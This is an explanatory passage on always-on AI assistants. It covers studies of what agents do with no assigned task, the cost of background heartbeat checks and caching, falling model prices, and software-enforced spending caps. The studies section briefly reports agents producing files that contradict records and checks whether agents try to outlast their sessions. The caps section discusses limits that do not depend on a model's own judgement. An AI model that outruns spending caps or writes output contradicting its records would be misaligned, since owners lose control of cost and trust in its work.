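Gwern's argument began from the observation that language models had not yet made a genuine breakthrough, which is no longer true. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, The Decoder reported. Live Science reported that in September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that about 10,000 agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

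Both were well-known problems that mathematicians had stated precisely decades earlier, so the models didn't need free association to find a question worth asking. They may still have combined distant ideas, but a stated problem determines which combinations count as progress. A mathematical proof can also be checked step by step, which filters ideas far more reliably than a critic's score for novelty. The 2026 results show that models can make discoveries without a day-dreaming loop, but not whether such a loop would find good questions that nobody has asked.

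Few researchers have tested anything like reviewing past sessions to look for new ideas. *ReMIND* (2026) describes a system that gives a model two concepts, such as the periodic table and tarot cards, and asks for an unexpected relationship between them. Its "dream" module uses the same prompts as its "wake" module but picks words more randomly.

In the closest test, *Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026) had base models, which have had no training as assistants, continue a single sentence for 4,500 tokens with no task. Without intervention, the models soon began repeating themselves. The software then reduced literal repetition and inserted the start of a new subject every few hundred tokens. In one story about a baker counting loaves, it inserted "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," and the model continued with an old woman and her strangely ill cat.

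An AI judge scored the interrupted passages 1.2 to 1.4 points higher for surprise on a 0-to-10 scale than passages with only the repetition control, and 0.7 to 0.9 points higher for connecting distant ideas. When the software rotated through the same four interruptions, the models often copied their own earlier text. The judge saw only the most recent 600 tokens, so it mistook the copying for surprise and connection. Using new interruptions avoided this problem, and the gain remained. But none of the methods produced a coherent longer text.

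Ono Filho also added a judge to the loop, corresponding to Gwern's critic, but it made no difference. In another test, the models had to write rules for packing items into as few containers as possible. Interrupting them with random changes of subject produced three to four times as many different rules that worked, but the best one was no better than before. Ono Filho's loop didn't draw on a store of personal notes and used fairly small models, so Gwern's full proposal remains untested.

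### What agents do without a task

An assistant may also run with no assigned task, as when OpenClaw's heartbeat fires without a checklist. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. He told them in the prompt that they had no task and could do what they wanted. They could save notes for later cycles and message a human operator, who replied but didn't start conversations.

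In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project. One run of OpenAI's o3 studied ant colonies, designed a search algorithm with "negative pheromones" that mark bad routes, and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, so whether the idea works is unknown. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. For example, a Gemini agent predicted its own next action and got it wrong. In the other seven, they wrote philosophy about their own nature.

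The agents' choice of activity depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 produced projects in all six of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy in all three of its runs. The prompt probably also influenced the choice, since it described the model as "an autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" and gave it little to work on except its own notes. Although many of the agents wrote about their own limits, none asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of the session.

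Later studies gave agents more to do. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 spent 30 hours on a simulated island without being told what to do. They all started from the same state but took up a range of activities. By contrast, the agents in *OpenLife* (2026), which ran in the "open world" outside a simulation, at first did almost nothing except react. As more agents joined, they reacted more to one another but still started little on their own.

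In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested agents in a setting closer to office work. They gave ten mostly small or older models the files of invented public services, such as a city's participatory budget or a hospital's staffing plan. The files contained unfinished work, such as pending reviews and inconsistent records. When given open-ended prompts such as "Do what you want," the agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or a task of their own in only 18.7%. In 80.3% of runs, they wrote no file and continued until they ran out of turns or time, often rereading the same files.

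A more specific prompt, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing," made almost no difference overall. This prompt resembles what a user might write in a heartbeat checklist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception and worked on at least one of the open issues in 87% of its runs, but in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records. When Kozachek and Srivastava gave the agents a definite task, to summarise the files, 86.0% of runs produced something, although only half of them read the records first.

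In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction. The software gave it no way to ask for one, so these runs counted as inactive. An assistant that can leave its user a question might do better. Newer models might also be more active, though Sonnet 4.5's results suggest that what they write would need checking.

Another approach is to decide beforehand what the agent may do with free time. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts working when its user has been away for 30 minutes. Without being given a specific task, it chooses from built-in routines for inspecting the system and improving its own tools. In the overnight session that the paper describes, the agent was allowed to write reports, build tools and do reversible maintenance, but not to publish anything, make payments or make destructive changes to the system.

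## What continuous running costs

A heartbeat costs money even when there is nothing to do. A single check costs less than nine cents in the example below, but a check every half hour adds up to 1,440 checks in a 30-day month, and a check every five minutes adds up to 8,640. The monthly bill can range from about 50 cents to more than $700, depending on the model, the interval and whether caching works.

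### The price of a check

The daily cost is

N × (C × p_in × k + O × p_out) + W

N is the number of wake-ups a day, C the number of tokens in the context, and O the number of output tokens, including reasoning. The prices per token are p_in for input and p_out for output. The caching factor k is 1 without caching. W is the cost of the extra turns in runs where there is work to do.

Suppose the manager's assistant has a context of 20,000 tokens and writes 200 tokens when it finds nothing. It reads 960,000 tokens a day if it wakes every 30 minutes, and 5.76 million if it wakes every five. A context of this size is easy to reach. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, its standard tools for using a web browser add about 6,600 tokens to each request, and its tools for operating a computer add about 4,500. Together, they would fill more than half of the 20,000 tokens before any information about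 the manager was added.

The table gives the cost of 30 days of checks that find nothing. The last column assumes the software changes the context once a day, so the assistant writes it to the one-hour cache once and then rereads it at a lower price.

| Model | Interval | No caching | One-hour cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 minutes | $121 | $16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 minutes | $726 | $74 |
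| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 30 minutes | $3.02 | $0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5 minutes | $18.14 | $2.71 |

Without caching, input makes up about 95% of the cost on both models. With a working cache, the 200 output tokens in each five-minute check on Opus cost about as much as the 20,000 input tokens, so it becomes worth keeping the model's reasoning short.

The cost rises when a check leads to further work. Suppose four checks a day each lead to nine more turns, and each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the context and produces 500 tokens of output. Each set of nine turns reads a total of 270,000 tokens and, on Opus, costs $1.17 without caching or about 23 cents with it. The half-hourly assistant then costs $8.71 a day without caching and $1.46 with it. With caching, the four runs that led to further work account for nearly two-thirds of the daily cost.

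Other charges are usually small, but some don't fall with a cheaper model. Anthropic's Managed Agents service charges 8 cents for each hour a session is running and nothing while it is idle, so 48 ten-second checks add about a cent a day. A web search costs one cent plus the tokens in its results. That is small compared with an uncached Opus check at 8.4 cents, but almost five times the cost of an uncached Haiku check.

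### Matching the interval to the cache

The caching factor, k, depends on whether the assistant wakes before its cache expires. On Opus 5.5, k is 0.05 when the model reads from the cache, 1.25 when it writes to the five-minute cache, and 2 when it writes to the one-hour cache.

| Interval | Cache | Does the cache last until the next check? | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 5 minutes | Yes | $2.98 |
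| 30 minutes | None | – | $4.03 |
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | No | $4.99 |
| 30 minutes | 1 hour | Yes | $0.54 |
| 55 minutes | 1 hour | Yes | $0.36 |
| 60 minutes | 1 hour | Probably not | $3.94 |

An assistant that wakes 360 times a day with a working cache costs less than one that wakes 48 times without caching. Moving the timer from 55 minutes to 60 could multiply the cost by about eleven, because any delay lets a one-hour cache expire, and rewriting it costs double the input price. A five-minute timer has the same problem with a five-minute cache. OpenClaw defaults to an hourly interval for people who connect with an Anthropic login, so the setting is worth checking for those who pay by the token.

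### Contexts that grow

Most assistants' contexts grow over time. Adding 1,000 tokens to every request uses another 48,000 input tokens a day at half-hour intervals, which costs $5.76 a month on Opus without caching. If the assistant's notes grow by 500 tokens a day and the software loads all of them, the context reaches 64,500 tokens on day 90. By then, the daily cost of the checks has risen from $4.03 to $12.58, even though the assistant is doing the same work.

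On Haiku the cost rises less evenly, because Anthropic charges five times as much for requests longer than 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count towards that length. At the same rate of growth, the context passes 100,000 tokens after 160 days, and the daily input cost jumps from 48 cents to about $2.41.

A memory store can grow without this effect if the model searches it and loads only what it needs. Conversation transcripts are harder to control because each heartbeat in the main session rereads whatever earlier work left there. Anthropic estimates that a typical research paper contains about 125,000 tokens. If the manager asks the assistant to read one and the full text stays in the session, half-hourly checks reread six million extra tokens over the next 24 hours. That costs $24 on Opus without caching and $1.20 with it.

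*I reduced my OpenClaw token usage by 10x* describes a user who slowed the heartbeat and found weeks later that the bill was still growing. Only by reading the logs did the user discover that none of the long-lived sessions had ever summarised its history, so every scheduled job and group-chat reply was rereading its own growing transcript. The user reset the old sessions, made the software summarise transcripts once they reached 500 kilobytes, and removed work that the heartbeat and a daily job were both doing. Daily use fell from about 2.2 million tokens to 256,000, and reducing the heartbeat to once a day accounted for only a small share of the drop. This is one person's setup, but it shows why it's worth measuring each session before changing the timer.

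### What agents spend when they work

The cost of a check is easy to calculate because the model does nearly the same thing each time, but the cost of real work, W, is much harder to predict. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured it for coding agents in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* They ran eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, four times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real faults in open-source software. All the models used the same agent software, OpenHands, which carried the full history forward from turn to turn.

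On average, an agent's task took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a coding question that the model answered in one response, and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. Input tokens accounted for most of the difference, because the agents kept rereading what they had already found.

Bai and colleagues then followed Claude Sonnet 4.5 through each stage of its work. Exploring the code took 30% of the turns and fixing it took 34%, with the rest going to setup, testing and finishing. Cache reads cost the most at every stage, even though cached tokens had by far the lowest price. Their cost rose steadily, while sudden jumps in spending came from turns that brought in new material, such as opening a file or running tests, or that produced a lot of text. Cache reads would probably make up a smaller share of the cost on the newest models, because Anthropic charges a tenth of the input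 price for them on Sonnet 4.5 but only a twentieth on Opus 5.5.

Costs also varied between attempts at the same problem. The most expensive of a model's four attempts typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

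Human experts estimated how long each problem would take a programmer, but these estimates only weakly predicted token use (a correlation of 0.32). About 7% of the problems rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour.

Token use varied widely between models. Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. On the 100 problems that no model solved, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens than on the 230 that every model solved, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop. A programmer may notice and interrupt an agent that fails this way during the day, but an agent running overnight can keep going until it gives up or reaches a limit.

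An agent's own estimate of its token use, made before it starts a task, is an unreliable guide to what it will spend. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the code and run commands, then had it predict its token use without fixing anything. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Every model tended to guess too low, especially for input tokens. The estimates could also be expensive. GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% of the task's cost on one, Sonnet 4.5 spent 32%, and two older Claude models spent more than twice the cost of the task.

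An assistant could still use such estimates to flag jobs that are likely to be expensive, but not to set an exact budget. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) describes a cheaper probe for predicting the cost of a new task, and reports that careful task descriptions can substantially reduce spending on some tasks. Careful descriptions are less useful for self-started work, because the assistant has to write them itself.

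All of these results come from programming problems with a definite end. An assistant preparing for a meeting might read less, but it has no test it can run to check whether the job is done.

### Making background work cheaper

The table applies one change at a time to the assistant that checks every half hour with Opus 5.5 and no caching.

| Change | Daily cost of checks |
|---|---|
| None | $4.03 |
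| Check only between 8:00 and midnight | $2.69 |
| Check once an hour | $2.02 |
| Process the checks in batches at half price | $2.02 |
| Cut the context from 20,000 tokens to 5,000 | $1.15 |
| Let ordinary code screen out 38 of the 48 checks | $0.84 |
| Use a one-hour cache | $0.54 |
| Use Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 |

Some of these savings combine well, such as using Haiku with a one-hour cache, which costs less than two cents a day. Others interfere with each other, and some make the assistant perform worse.

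**Code before the model.** Running ordinary code first avoids paying for a model call when nothing has happened. Apidog's *openclaw heartbeat* describes checks such as measuring free disk space or counting waiting messages, which use no tokens and always give the same result for the same input. The model runs only if a check finds something. This works less well for an inbox than for a disk. If the manager gets 80 emails spread over the day, every half-hourly check will find new mail, so the code needs a more selective rule, such as looking for messages from people she is about to meet, although that rule will miss an urgent email from a stranger.

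A smaller model, Haiku, can also do the first reading and call Opus when something seems important. But the two models can't share a cache, so Opus has to read the context in full each time Haiku calls it, which costs 8.4 cents. Opus with a working one-hour cache costs 54 cents a day for all 48 checks. Using Haiku first is cheaper only if it calls Opus no more than about six times a day, and the manager's four real tasks already account for most of those calls. If Haiku raises many false alarms, it is cheaper to let Opus do every check. If Haiku misses something, the manager may lose more than the few cents saved.

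**A shorter context.** OpenClaw users can run heartbeats in a fresh session, and they can also load only the heartbeat checklist from the assistant's standing files. Both settings save tokens by leaving out information the model might need. Removing unused tools is a safer first step. In *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, an Anthropic article, Martin (2026) recommends keeping descriptions of rarely used tools out of the context until the model looks them up.

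Martin also tested several savings together on Opus 5.5, using an automated cost audit.

| Benchmark | Main changes | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | Caching | 73% |
| Questions about office documents | Batches and shorter documents | 72% |
| Legal tasks | Caching, less reasoning and batches | 67% |
| Software repairs | Less reasoning and shorter output | 24% |

Martin reports almost no change in accuracy on the first three. The repair agent already used caching, which helps explain its smaller saving. Outside tests would be useful because the company sells both the models and the audit tool. The caching and batch discounts, however, follow directly from the price list.

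The wording of instructions affects cost too. Martin found that telling Opus 5 to "be maximally thorough" led to dozens of unnecessary searches, and that telling it to verify everything twice made it look up each order again before issuing a refund. Someone might easily put either instruction in a heartbeat checklist, where it would apply 48 times a day.

**Work that can wait.** Anthropic charges half price for requests sent in batches, which don't get an immediate reply. Doubleword's *OpenClaw Quickstart* advertises a similar service for background agents at up to a quarter of the usual cost, with one tier that takes about five minutes and a cheaper one that takes hours. Batches suit jobs that need only one request, such as summarising a long document overnight. An agent that needs ten turns would have to wait for a result ten times. Anthropic doesn't offer the discount for Managed Agents,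 so developers who want it have to run the agent loop themselves.

**A local model.** Someone who runs a model on their own computer pays no token price, even if the assistant checks every minute. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. Models that capable would be good enough for many checks.

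The computer still uses electricity. If a check keeps a 300-watt graphics card busy for ten seconds, 48 checks a day use 0.04 kilowatt-hours. Leaving a 50-watt computer on all day for those checks uses 1.2 kilowatt-hours, 30 times as much. These figures are illustrative, but a home computer could easily use more energy staying on than running the checks.

### Falling prices

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They compared the lowest cost of reaching the same score at different times on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per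 question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 66% a quarter, and two years later it falls by 32% a quarter.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the price of a fixed level of quality falls by about 70% a year, but the average price buyers pay per token falls by only 17%. Models already on the market mostly keep their list prices. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compared more than 21,000 posted prices and found that they fell by about 10% a year for the same models and by about 50% a year after adjusting for quality. Reasoning models used more tokens per task as each token became cheaper, so Zhu found no fall in the price of a completed task.

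These findings are compatible. Roodman and Bye measure what someone would pay if they always switched to the cheapest adequate model. A heartbeat is closer to that case than most uses of AI, because noticing an urgent email doesn't get harder each year. If the 13-fold fall applied to it, the $121 monthly bill would drop to about $9 in a year. But the manager would have to change models to get that saving, and a cheaper model with the same science score might be worse at judging what is urgent.

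New models can also save money by using fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of a set of difficult mathematics problems. The April 2025 model used about 43 million output tokens, and the December model used about five million. Because the newer model's tokens were more expensive, the total cost fell only about threefold.

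Cheaper cache reads matter even more to an agent that runs all day. Anthropic priced Opus 5.5's basic tokens 20% below Opus 5's and its cache reads 60% below, which helps explain the 78% saving on long coding tasks. For the manager's assistant, each check now costs 20% less without caching and 47% less with it.

### Rising use

Lower prices reduce the bill only if use grows more slowly than prices fall, and total spending is still rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, with spending growing about fourfold a year. The world's hardware capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that, by an upper estimate, nearly two billion agents could soon run on cheap models.

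The spending and capacity figures can't show how much always-on assistants contribute, because neither separates background work from work that people requested, and Anthropic's spending also includes the cost of developing new models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a fixed capability fell five- to tenfold a year, while the price of running the leading models rose three- to eighteenfold, so people who always want the best model face rising costs.

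An individual user can also use up the savings without choosing a better model. If the price of a check falls 13-fold, but the manager has her assistant check every five minutes instead of every 30 and lets its context double, she still pays about 90% of what she paid before.

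## Limits enforced from outside the model

Agents tend to underestimate how many tokens a task will use, and some keep working on problems they can't solve. Someone who leaves an assistant running overnight therefore needs a limit that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. An enforced cap uses software outside the model to count the tokens the assistant has used and block further work once the total reaches a set amount. Developers can also show the model a budget so that it can pace itself, but that alone doesn't stop it from going over.

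An enforced cap can apply to a single request, a session, a user's subscription or an organisation. Narrower caps stop a runaway job sooner, but they don't limit how many jobs start.

### One request

Developers can set max_tokens on each request to limit how many output tokens, including reasoning tokens, the model may produce. When the model reaches the limit, the provider's servers stop it and return what it has written. The answer may break off mid-sentence, or contain no visible text if the model was still reasoning. The developer's software can try again with a higher limit, but the provider charges for both attempts.

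The max_tokens limit doesn't cover input, which is most of what an uncached heartbeat costs. Reading 20,000 tokens with Claude Opus 5.5 costs 8 cents before the model writes anything. Output can add at most another 8 cents with max_tokens at 4,000, or 64 cents at 32,000. A low setting saves money only if the model would have written more, and a setting that is too low wastes the whole request. An agent loop can also send any number of requests, so max_tokens doesn't limit the total cost of a job.

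### One session

*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide that Anthropic published in July, demonstrates a dollar cap on a session in the company's Managed Agents service. The developer sets the cap in whole US cents when creating the session, so "10" means ten cents. According to Anthropic's *Session budgets*, the platform adds up the session's tokens, web searches and running time at public list prices. Customers with a negotiated discount therefore reach the cap before their actual bill reaches that amount. Subagents work in their own threads, but all the threads draw on the same budget.

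The platform checks the session's total spending before each model request. A request that starts below the cap finishes even if it takes the total past the cap, and each thread can have one such request in progress. If ten subagents each send a 20-cent request just before the total reaches a $5 cap, the session could end at nearly $7.

When a session reaches its cap, it pauses with its conversation and files intact. It records the results of tools that were already running but doesn't send them to the model, and it rejects new messages. Once the developer raises the cap above the amount already spent, the session automatically resumes the interrupted work.

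Developers can attach a budget only when they create the session. They can raise or lower it later, but if they remove it, they can't put it back. A developer who forgets the budget on a long-lived session has to start a new session to get one.

In Avilla's demonstration, an agent with a spending cap of $0.10 had to write a brief on companies that sell software for monitoring computer systems. It was instructed to keep researching until it was confident that the brief was complete. The agent ran a script that made ten web searches, and the session paused at $0.12 after 14 seconds of work. Avilla describes the budget as counting only tokens, but at a cent each, the searches would account for $0.10 of the total.

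The agent had not written any of the brief. Avilla tried to lower the cap to one cent, which the platform refused because the session had already spent more, and then raised it to $5. After dozens more searches and page visits, the agent finished the brief at a total cost of $1.83. The original cap was about a twentieth of that, so if nobody had raised it, the 12 cents would have produced none of the brief.

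### Docker's budgets for money, tokens and time

Docker, which makes tools for packaging and running software, offers budgets in its agent program. The example in Docker's *Budget* limits a run to 50 cents, 100,000 tokens and ten minutes, and the run ends when it passes any of the three. The time limit counts only the time agents spend working, so an assistant doesn't use it up while idle between heartbeats.

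The token limit counts everything the model reads, including cached text. An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of context and adds 2,000 per turn would have read more than 100,000 tokens in total by about its seventh turn. With caching, most of those tokens would cost a small fraction of the normal price. For an agent that rereads a lot, a money limit is closer to what its owner cares about.

Developers can also assign one named budget to several agents, which then share it. If each agent had its own 50-cent budget, one agent could start nine others and the group could spend $5.

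Docker ends the run at the limit and doesn't offer to continue. It writes a message that names the limit and the amounts, such as $0.0312 used of $0.0300. The developer has to edit the configuration to raise the limit. This makes it harder to raise it without thinking, but it is inconvenient if the agent was one step from finishing.

Docker keeps its counters in the server's memory, so they reset to zero when the server restarts, even if the agent resumes a stored conversation. An assistant meant to run for months will restart now and then for updates, and each restart gives it a full allowance. If a fault made the server restart every ten minutes, an assistant with a 50-cent budget could spend up to $72 a day.

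LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many providers' models, has a similar weakness. Its counters for each session expire after an hour by default, according to LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets*.

| | Anthropic | Docker | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Tokens, searches and running time, at list price | Money, tokens or working time | Cost of model calls |
| When it checks | Before each model request | Between turns | Before each model call |
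| What it does at the limit | Pauses the session | Ends the run | Refuses the call |
| When the count starts again | With a new session | With a new session or a server restart | With a new session or, by default, after an hour |

Spending limits set in money also depend on knowing each model's price. Anthropic refuses to create a budgeted session if any model in the session has no list price. Docker displays a warning and counts such a model as free. Counting it as free is reasonable for a model on the developer's own computer but risky for a paid service that Docker doesn't recognise.

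### One user's plan

Subscribers to an AI app pay a fixed monthly price for a usage allowance. The provider counts use across the whole account, so background runs and the user's own chats usually draw on the same allowance.

On 20 May 2026, Google replaced the Gemini app's daily prompt limits with limits on computing use, according to an email to subscribers that 9to5Google (2026) quotes. Google calculates usage from the complexity of the prompt, the features it uses and the length of the chat. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit. Google publishes the plans' allowances only relative to one another. AI Pro allows four times as much as the free service, and the most expensive Ultra plan allows 20 times as much as Pro.

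A prompt limit counts a heartbeat that rereads months of conversation the same as a one-line question, whereas a computing limit counts the heartbeat as more use. A computing limit also makes an agent's use hard to predict. On Google's developer forum, Bob_E complained in *Gemini Ultra AI with Spark* that searching for a family holiday and cleaning up an inbox had used up the day's Ultra allowance in less than 90 minutes. This is one user's experience, but Google doesn't publish the size of the allowance, so the user could hardly have known in advance.

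When users reach the cap on Google's largest models, the app moves them to smaller ones (Google, 2026). Someone in a chat can see that the answers have got worse, but an overnight assistant might start misjudging which emails are urgent without anyone noticing.

Google's research app, Gemini Notebook, lets users at their limit defer a video or slide deck, which the app then generates automatically later (Shin, 2026, *We’re introducing flexible usage limits for Gemini Notebook*). Deferral suits background work well because nobody is waiting for the result.

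Claude's plans also combine five-hour and weekly limits. Anthropic states that the five-hour period starts with the user's first message and the weekly limit resets at a fixed time. Subscribers who reach either limit can wait or switch to pay-as-you-go pricing, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*. EconoTimes' *Claude Duet’s Background Checks Draw on Subscribers’ Plan Limits* (2026) reports that the assistant Claude Duet reviews connected accounts every few hours and that these reviews use the same allowance as ordinary conversations. Heavy background work overnight can therefore leave the user with less of that allowance for the day.

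### Why flat prices and always-on agents conflict

A flat price works when most subscribers use far less than the maximum, because their fees help pay for the heavy users. People who type their own requests rarely get near the maximum. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) puts their use at dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests. Even with caching, the manager's half-hourly assistant would cost about $44 a month at list prices, more than twice a $20 subscription. If every subscriber had such an assistant, few light users would be left to help cover the cost.

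When Anthropic announced weekly limits in July 2025, it gave continuous use as a reason. It wrote that some of Claude Code's biggest fans were "running it continuously in the background, 24/7" (quoted in Willison, 2025). One user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage" on a $200 plan, at least a hundred times the plan's price. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

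In an email to subscribers quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic also blamed round-the-clock background use for straining capacity. It expected most subscribers to the $200 plan to get 240 to 480 hours a week with Sonnet 4 and 24 to 40 hours with Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so one agent could run nonstop on Sonnet but for less than a quarter of the week on Opus.

OpenClaw made always-on agents a bigger problem. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans to power OpenClaw and similar outside tools, and told them to pay for that use separately. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns" of these tools, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). He also said Anthropic was giving priority to customers of its own products, so the rule protected those products as well as capacity. OpenClaw's creator objected to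 the rule.

In May, Anthropic said that plans would cover outside tools again, but through a separate monthly credit. In June it paused that change, and outside apps continued to draw on the ordinary subscription limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). In October it added monthly credits to some plans for agents that developers run through its paid interface.

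Meanwhile, Anthropic loosened the limits. Its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% from May to August, and a permanent 25% increase followed in September (Saini, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, 2026). In October, Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan but left the weekly limit unchanged (EconoTimes, *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers*, 2026). Dropping the five-hour limit mostly allows more work in short bursts, and the weekly limit still restrains an agent that runs continuously.

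### One organisation

Organisations that pay by the token usually have a monthly spending cap. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists standard caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000, depending on the customer's tier, and customers can set a lower one. When an organisation reaches its tier's cap, Anthropic refuses all its requests until the next month or until Anthropic grants a higher limit, which stops every agent in the organisation. An agent in the middle of a job gets an error, even if it retries, but any work its software has already saved is kept.

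Providers also limit requests and tokens per minute, but these limits are too high to control spending. At Anthropic's lowest standard limits, a customer can send Opus 5.5 two million uncached input tokens a minute and receive 400,000 output tokens. That costs $16 a minute, which would use up a $500 monthly cap in about half an hour.

A company can divide its account into workspaces and cap each one. According to Mistral's *Manage Workspace usage and limits*, a workspace has no monthly cap until an administrator sets one.

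A company can also cap each person's spending. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that checks a developer's daily, weekly and monthly spending before passing on each request. A group limit applies to each member separately, so a default of $500 a month for 200 developers allows up to $100,000 a month in total. The gateway counts each day from midnight UTC (7 p.m. in New York in winter).

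If the gateway can't reach its database, it lets requests through by default, so that a database fault doesn't stop everyone's work. Administrators can configure it to refuse them instead. Refusing is the better choice for background work, because nobody is waiting for the results and nobody would see the spending grow.

### Where the caps fall short

A session cap doesn't limit an agent's total spending, because the agent can run any number of sessions. Anthropic describes always-on agents as acting across many sessions, and its scheduler copies the cap to each new one. The weekly job in Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments* has a $20 cap, so it can spend $20 every week. If the same job ran every hour, it could spend $480 a day without exceeding its cap.

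Event-based triggers are even less predictable. Suppose each incoming email starts a session with a 50-cent cap. The manager's usual 80 emails could cost up to $40 a day, and a mailing-list fault that delivered 1,000 could cost up to $500. An attacker could also send that many on purpose.

A pause can also leave work half done. Suppose the assistant is moving the next morning's budget meeting from nine to ten, and reaches its cap after telling three of the five people who need to know. The session's files and conversation are intact, but the other two people still expect to meet at nine. If the manager raises the cap at half past nine, the assistant resumes from the previous night's conversation and may send the last two messages even though nine o'clock has passed.

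Developers can reduce this risk by having the agent prepare everything first, then having ordinary code send all the messages in one step without further model requests. After a pause, the agent should check the calendar and its sent mail before continuing. The software also has to tell someone about the pause. When Anthropic's workplace assistant, Claude Tag, reaches its monthly limit, it tells the person who made the request that it couldn't finish. If nobody requested the work, the software has to notify the user or an administrator.

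Avilla suggests that a supervisor program can get a notification when a session reaches its cap and decide whether to raise it. If the supervisor always adds another dollar, the cap no longer limits spending. Using a model to judge whether the work is going well isn't much safer, because models are often poor at recognising a hopeless task. Pay-as-you-go credits can have the same effect on a subscription, since work continues past the plan's limit and the user pays for it.

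Some systems let a person decide whether to raise a limit. Anthropic's enterprise plan has a queue where members can request a higher monthly limit. This works for employees during the day, but an agent that reaches its limit at two in the morning may have to wait until nine for someone to review its request.

### Layered caps for one assistant

The manager's assistant is an example of how several caps can limit spending when one of them fails. It runs on Opus 5.5 with a one-hour cache, checks every half hour in a new session, and does about four real tasks a day. Its background work normally costs about $1.46 a day. The amounts in the table are illustrative.

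| What the cap covers | Amount | Who enforces it | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 4,000 output tokens | The model provider | The answer breaks off |
| One run | $0.50 | The agent platform | The session pauses |
| Unrequested work in one day | $3 | The software that starts runs | No more background runs that day |
| Requested work in one day | $5 | The software that starts runs | The manager can approve more |
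| Everything in one month | $250 | The model provider | All requests fail until the next month or until someone raises the limit |

A run with real work normally costs about 24 cents, so the 50-cent cap leaves room for a task that takes twice as much.

The separate daily allowance for unrequested work keeps excessive background work overnight from using up the tokens the manager needs in the morning. It covers heartbeats, runs started by an email, and wake-ups the agent sets for itself. If self-set wake-ups counted as requested work, the agent could use the manager's allowance for background work just by scheduling it.

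Anthropic already has a similar limit for routines in Claude Code, which run without a person watching. According to Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*, each account has a daily cap on routine runs, in addition to the plan's ordinary limits. One-off runs don't count towards the cap, and all other runs count equally, whether they cost a cent or $5.

To enforce the $3 allowance, the software sets aside $1 before each background run and returns whatever the run doesn't use. If less than $1 is left, no run starts. The $1 covers the 50-cent run cap and the one request that may take the run past it. If the software limits the context to 40,000 tokens, that request costs at most 40 cents, even when the provider writes the whole context to the one-hour cache and the model uses its full output allowance. The remaining 10 cents can cover a few web searches.

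If a bug puts the current time at the start of the context, every check writes to the cache and none reads from it. Reading the 20,000 tokens from the cache costs 0.4 cents, but writing them to the one-hour cache costs 16 cents. With 0.4 cents of output, an empty check then costs 16.4 cents instead of 0.8, which adds up to $7.87 a day. Each check is well below the run cap of 50 cents, so only the daily allowance limits the spending. If the day starts at midnight, the 13th check, at 6 a.m., brings the total to $2.13, and the software starts no more checks that day.

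The assistant has then stopped just before the manager needs it. The software should send her a fixed message, which requires no model. It could also reserve part of the allowance for jobs with a deadline, such as notes for a nine o'clock meeting. Her own requests still work because they have a separate allowance.

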